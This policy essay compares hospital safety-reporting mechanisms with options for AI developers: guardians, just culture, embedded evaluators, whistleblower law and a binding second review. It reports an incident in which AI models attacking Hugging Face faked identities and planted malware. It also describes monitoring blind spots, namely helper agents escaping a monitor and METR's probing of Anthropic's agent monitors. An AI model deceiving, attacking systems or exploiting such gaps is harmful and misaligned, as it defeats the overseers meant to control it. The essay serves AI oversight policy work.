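The contrast is weaker for ordinary failures. Even at Bristol, clinicians disputed what the deaths meant, and AI developers now have incidents to study. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated for months, faked identities and planted malware. An engineer who warns about weak monitoring can now point to an accident, as Bolsin could point to deaths, but it is still much harder to persuade people of dangers that have never occurred.

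### Moving the safety teams

An engineer with a worrying test result needs a senior colleague who will pursue it. At OpenAI, the teams most likely to do so have changed repeatedly. The dates below come from The Next Web's coverage, including its earlier report, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

| Team | What happened |
|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024 after both leaders left |
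| AGI Readiness | Closed in October 2024 when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months |
| Preparedness | Reportedly disbanded at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI seem to agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. That same July, OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president responsible for both research and safety.

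Critics see a loss of independence. A safety team inside research has less power to delay a launch than one that reports separately, and if each subject has its own leader, nobody is clearly responsible for the overall judgement. Experienced allies have also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, the former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams among recent departures.

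OpenAI argues that safety staff should influence a model from the start. Chen wanted them to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions. A central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while people who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. The August slowdown also came after the reorganisation, so somebody at OpenAI could still stop a model, although the company has not said who.

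Hospital experience supports both arguments, depending on the task. Martin and colleagues favoured guardians who were close to staff, because people bring vague worries to someone they know. But Martha's Rule sends a clinician from another team when a worried nurse disagrees with the ward's doctors. Moving safety staff closer to engineering may therefore help OpenAI find hazards but make it harder for an engineer to win an argument about a release. How the company handles the next model that reaches a critical threshold will be a better test of the arrangement than the organisation chart, if outsiders learn who raised the alarm and whether the company listened.

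### What matters most for choosing a mechanism

The most important difference is that no outside body can require AI developers to have a channel for raising safety concerns and then check that channel. A developer can abandon most of its internal arrangements whenever they become inconvenient, so a mechanism that works only while executives support it is much weaker there than in a hospital.

The evidence is also harder to judge, because it often concerns secret work and harm that hasn't happened. A tribunal two years later can decide whether a company mistreated an engineer, but not whether to release the model. The release decision needs people who understand the technology, have permission to see it, and did not make the original choice.

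Financial incentives are more complicated at AI developers than in hospitals. Some senior staff can comfortably afford to lose their jobs and mainly need someone to act on their concerns. Newer staff have yet to receive most of their pay, and compensation for a year's lost salary would not cover their losses, so they need protection for their shares.

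## Which hospital mechanisms could work at AI developers, and in what form?

A developer could, without anyone's permission, appoint a guardian, adopt a just-culture policy and give staff a right to a second review. Outside investigators have already worked inside two AI companies at the companies' invitation. Only lawmakers and courts can protect staff from retaliation in a way that a company cannot undo. All of these mechanisms would need changes, because the NHS versions depend on contracts, inspectors and laws that mostly have no equivalent at an AI developer.

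Suppose a company is testing its new model as an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself and can start helper agents to do parts of them. A week before the planned release, an evaluator, an employee who tests new models for dangerous abilities, finds that the monitoring software watches the main agent but misses whatever the helpers do. She wants the company to stop testing until someone fixes the software, but her manager says there is no time.

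The flaw is realistic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found a similar one at Anthropic in 2026 and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

### A guardian the executives cannot dismiss

Hospital guardians brought some hidden hazards to managers' attention, but nobody has shown that they made retaliation rarer. They were most effective when they had enough time for the job and leaders wanted to hear bad news. An AI developer can easily afford a full-time guardian, but it is less certain that its leaders would want to hear bad news, and no standard contract would oblige the developer to keep the post if they lost interest.

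At an AI developer, the guardian would have to tell executives that a release they want may need to wait. If those executives set the guardian's pay, and much of it is in company shares, the guardian has a strong incentive to go easy on them. A developer could weaken that incentive by having the board's safety committee appoint the guardian for a fixed term, paying only in cash, and letting only the committee end the appointment. It could also bar the guardian from taking another job at the company immediately afterwards. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors already have such rules, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar cooling-off period for outside evaluators. These measures would not make the guardian independent, because the company would still pay the salary.

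Two 2023 papers propose versions of this role for AI developers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* suggests that internal auditors, who check a company's controls and report to its board, could act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. They could take a case to the board and advise the person on protecting themselves, though the paper notes that auditors don't typically do this. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests giving the job to an ethics board, which would be closer to an independent ombudsman if it sat outside the company. Staff would have to trust the board and know about its commitment to this role, and at least one member would need relevant expertise. The paper also suggests that the board could help a whistleblower leak information to the press or a government agency, but a company is unlikely to set up and pay for a board that does that.

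With a guardian in place, the evaluator could describe the gap on Monday afternoon. The guardian would ask the head of testing for a written answer by Wednesday and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, go to the chair of the safety committee on Thursday. The evaluator's only protection would be the guardian keeping her name secret.

Keeping an employee's name secret may not protect her if only six people know how the monitoring works. One possible remedy is the survey method used in Bangladeshi factories, which randomly records some "no" answers as "yes", but it works badly with so few people. If software changed 20% of "no" answers, the chance of at least one recorded "yes" would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, even if none of the six had a concern. The guardian would therefore learn almost nothing from a recorded "yes".

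A routine question works better in a small team. Before every release, the guardian could ask the head of testing to list everything the monitors do not cover. The guardian would ask whether or not anyone had complained, so the question would not expose a complainant. Opening the anonymous line to all staff also helps. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company can identify a reporter more easily if only a few people may use the channel.

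### Just culture for mistakes and for contacts with outsiders

Nobody has shown that just-culture policies made hospital staff less afraid to report errors. These policies depend on staff believing that whoever distinguishes mistakes from recklessness will be fair. OpenAI's staff have limited grounds for that belief after the October dismissals, which the company investigated and decided by itself.

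A fair process would have had to establish how Jasmine Wang came to open a sensitive message in an executive's email and what she did next. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after their dismissal, she could still see the executive's email because the IT department had not removed her access, and the messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She clicked on the message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

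If that account is complete, she made a slip and reported it herself, and under Marx's method the company would support her and fix the inbox. If OpenAI has evidence that she went looking for the message, discipline was reasonable. A panel with at least one member from outside the company could have examined that evidence in private. Her former colleagues would then have known better whether it is safe to admit a mistake.

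In the evaluator's case, just culture would mainly help the colleague who set up the monitoring. He may have turned off its tracking of helper agents because it slowed the tests, intending to turn it back on later. If he expects to lose his job, he may insist that the gap doesn't matter, and the evaluator will have to argue with him as well as with her manager. He can help close the gap if he expects coaching instead. Mersey Care gave its managers 72 hours to review an incident, and under the same limit the evaluator would have an answer by Thursday. Just culture would not protect the evaluator herself, because she has made no mistake.

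Just culture helps less when a manager knows about a gap in monitoring and continues a test anyway. The company could require anyone who does this to sign a short record of the risk and the reason for accepting it. This would not stop the test, but everyone would know who made the decision, and some managers would fix the monitoring software instead of signing.

### An investigator already inside the company

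England's safe-space investigators and Denmark's protected reporting system both shield what staff tell them, but nobody has shown that either made care safer. Both depend on a statute and on a public body with the right expertise. American AI developers have no equivalent body, but they have started to let private, independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues call this arrangement an embedded assessment.

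The first assessments were small. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company did not know about. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their report.

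Anthropic's chief executive has since promised outside evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's has promised them access similar to employees'. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but it did so under an accord that President Trump called "morally binding", so a company could go back on the accord without breaking the law.

An embedded outside evaluator would be the best existing option for receiving an internal evaluator's warning. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to interview staff, attend important meetings and read internal messages, so she could find one in the office. The outside evaluator could then start a helper agent on a company laptop and see whether the monitor detected it.

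If the investigator examines the evidence on the company's own machines, no document has to leave the building. This also answers much of the objection that warnings may leak secret or dangerous information. Charnock and colleagues suggest further safeguards, such as logging what evaluators open and restricting the copies they take offsite.

Investigators also need someone to act on what they find. METR's public report on Anthropic describes no formal process for cases where the company declines to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that findings go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body if the concern is serious or nobody resolves it, and to a government body only in the most serious cases. They don't specify what should trigger each step. A sensible rule would be that the evaluator gets an answer from the safety executive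 within 24 hours and from the board committee by Friday.

Developers may resist outside assessment because evaluators could accidentally see trade secrets or find misconduct that damages the company. Courts may also be able to demand documents once a company has shared them. Charnock and colleagues discuss one concession, a clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the public would then learn only that an assessment had happened.

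Critics of the voluntary approach think it leaves companies too much control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate in September to make independent audits mandatory. They listed whistleblower protections only among further measures that deserve attention. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois already requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its frontier AI law. American nuclear plants face much closer scrutiny, with at least two government inspectors based at each.

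The evaluator could not count on the law to protect her when she spoke to an outside evaluator. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not to private auditors. The dismissals at OpenAI make this a practical worry. Koch notes that they came two days after the company's president signed the White House accord.

Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and they ask for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. Such rules would have to distinguish official business from private leaks, since a message to someone at Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, could have been either. OpenAI told NPR that it has not abandoned its commitment to safety.

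### Hotlines and secure channels to government

Some proposals would send the evaluator's concern straight to the government. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an earlier guide from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends a hotline or a designated office to receive warnings about AI. It suggests an agency with experience handling sensitive AI information, such as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. If the law protected only reports made through that channel, companies would have less reason to worry about their trade secrets.

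LawAI notes that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them. Federal law already lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. That exception would not cover an evaluator who had to describe a secret design to explain a danger that broke no law. A secure channel to officials cleared to see such material would therefore also require changing trade-secret law to protect these disclosures.

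California's attorney general already runs a hotline, but its staff pass reports on to whichever authority seems appropriate, and the law does not guarantee that callers' identities will stay confidential. Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that agencies need to employ technical experts or have ready access to them. That would also help agencies handle large numbers of weak reports, because an expert can dismiss a mistaken report much faster than a lawyer who doesn't know the technology.

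A hotline would probably be too slow for a release a week away. Ganz and Koch recommend deadlines like those in the European directive, which gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond. Under those deadlines, the evaluator might receive her acknowledgement on the day of the release. A government channel is better suited to a hazard that continues for months, such as a company that never monitors its helper agents.

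Private channels have similar limits. Psst, a platform described in Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, lets AI workers anywhere document and submit concerns securely. It may help workers in countries with weak legal protection, but it cannot make a company respond to their concerns.

### A law that counts shares and visas

Whistleblower laws have compensated some hospital staff after the harm was done. American workplaces generally had fewer serious accidents where courts made retaliation expensive. The safety benefit seems to depend on the employer having a lot to lose. SB 53's $10,000 penalty is too small for that, so staff at AI developers depend on what they can win in court.

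How much a whistleblower could win depends on whether courts count equity as pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44–57% of it in equity. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act proposed in Congress, a worker who won would get double back pay. If a court left out equity, double pay for a year would be between $479,000 and $624,000, roughly what the engineer would have earned that year anyway. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count equity, but they want the law to say so. They also want temporary permission to stay in the country for whistleblowers whose visas depend on their jobs.

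Ganz and Koch recommend that the law protect warnings people give as part of their normal duties, which may be the most important change for the evaluator. Finding safety problems is her job, so her employer could argue that reporting the gap was ordinary work, not whistleblowing. Without this change, the AI staff best placed to see hazards would be among the easiest to leave unprotected.

Sayidali and colleagues propose, on the model of a California rule, that any punishment within 90 days of a report count as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The rule would have required OpenAI to prove its account if the case reached court.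 The proposal would share the weaknesses of the similar 180-day rule in the bill for health workers.

The federal proposal might not cover someone who works for an outside testing organisation, because it protects a company's own employees and contractors. Gitau and colleagues compare this gap with one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud. The government dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress widened the law in 2010. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

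The open disagreement is mostly about how far protection should reach. LawAI notes that some prominent opponents of a tougher California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, approved of SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that covering contractors and third parties would cost more, since developers might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. Campaigners' advice on going to the press also varies. Ganz and Koch advise against seeking protection for public disclosure, and call such protection unprecedented in the United States. In the same month, they and two colleagues recommended it when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent.

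None of these laws would require an answer before the evaluator's Monday deadline. Under SB 53, her employer would have to send her a monthly update, but the first might arrive three weeks after the release. The law could discourage her employer from punishing her, but it would not fix the gap in the monitoring.

### A second review of tests and releases

Martha's Rule changed some patients' treatment, and the emergency teams in the MERIT trial received far more calls but did not reliably reduce deaths. Both schemes depended on a standing team, separate from the ward, that could judge the case and arrive quickly. A large developer has the experts to form such a team but usually lacks the separation, because its safety staff may report to the same leaders as the people preparing the release.

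A second review of testing conditions would be much easier to run than a review of whether a model is safe to release. The evaluator's claim resembles a claim that a patient is deteriorating, because someone can check it within hours. Reviewers start a helper agent, have it do something forbidden and see whether the monitor reacts. No such test can settle whether a model will help somebody build a weapon next year. A developer could therefore begin with testing and make the result binding. The process could run as follows:

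1. Anyone who builds or tests the model can ask for a review of a specific test condition. The request names the condition and no person.
2. Two reviewers from another part of the company, or one of them and an embedded outside evaluator, start work within a few hours. The head of testing has to give them access.
3. They examine the system itself and report within 24 hours.
4. If they confirm the problem, testing pauses until someone fixes it. An executive can overrule them only in writing, with a copy to the board's safety committee the same day.
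5. The person who asked receives the reasons, whatever the result.

The evaluator would have her answer by Tuesday evening. A repair as fast as Anthropic's would leave four days before the release, including the weekend. She would need less protection than under the other mechanisms because she has accused nobody and the reviewers, not she, would stop the test. She would still need the guardian or the law if her manager resented the delay.

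For release decisions, the right would have to be weaker. Reviewers could check within a few days whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims and meets its own framework, and the board committee could read their view before approving the release. This goes further than OpenAI's current policy, under which the compliance team checks only how a decision was made. Executives could still argue that a delay would help a less careful rival, but they would have to make that argument to directors who had the reviewers' findings.

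Hospital staff in MERIT called the teams too seldom, the opposite of the flood of weak requests that executives may fear. AI researchers are probably more forthcoming, since more than a thousand employees signed the open letter about pacing AI development. If 20 requests arrived before each release and each took two reviewers a whole day, the reviews would cost $320,000 per release, even at $2 million a year per reviewer, or about $8,000 per working day. This is less than a thousandth of the yearly revenue threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53.

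The greater drawback would be delay, so only a confirmed problem should pause anything, not a request by itself. A request made in the last day before a release would still need a short hold, because managers could otherwise stall until the release went out. The company would have to accept that some people might abuse the hold, perhaps limiting it to 24 hours per release.

### Which to adopt first

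The table ranks the mechanisms by the evidence from hospitals and other workplaces, and by how easily an AI developer or a government could adopt them. Both rankings are judgement calls, especially in the middle.

| Mechanism | Strength of evidence | Ease of adoption | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law against retaliation | 1st: fewer serious injuries where firing became costly, but not tested on patients | 5th | Lawmakers, or courts in some states |
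| Second-review right | 2nd: more calls for help in a randomised trial, no reliable fall in deaths | 3rd | The developer |
| Guardian | 3rd: some hidden hazards found, no sign of less retaliation | 1st | The developer |
| Just culture | 4th: no link with better scores in US hospitals, one hopeful case without a comparison group | 2nd | The developer |
| Protected independent investigator | 5th: no measured effect on safety in health care | 4th | The developer can invite one, but only a law can protect the witnesses |

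The law comes first because Johnson and colleagues measured actual injuries and could compare states, although few of the workers they studied were hospital whistleblowers. The evidence on the second review has a stronger experimental design, but MERIT's main result was disappointing. Anyone who gives more weight to evidence from hospitals could reasonably put the second review first.

The investigator ranks last because of the hospital record, but AI developers have already produced better evidence. METR's pilot at Anthropic revealed vulnerabilities that the company then knew to fix. But Anthropic volunteered, so the result is a poor guide to how a reluctant developer would behave.

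The mechanisms that are easiest to adopt also depend most on the company's goodwill. A company could appoint a guardian next month and then make the post ineffective by giving the guardian no time for it, as some NHS trusts did. The guardian would be more useful with the power to call a second review, because a frightened evaluator could then start one without signing the request. Neither the post nor this power requires legislation, and the main drawbacks are a few salaries and an occasional delay.

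Making a second review binding against the executives' wishes would require a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. An evaluator who found a gap in the monitoring could then tell an official with the power to stop the release.

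Officials could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, a worried evaluator would depend mainly on whatever her employer had chosen to set up.
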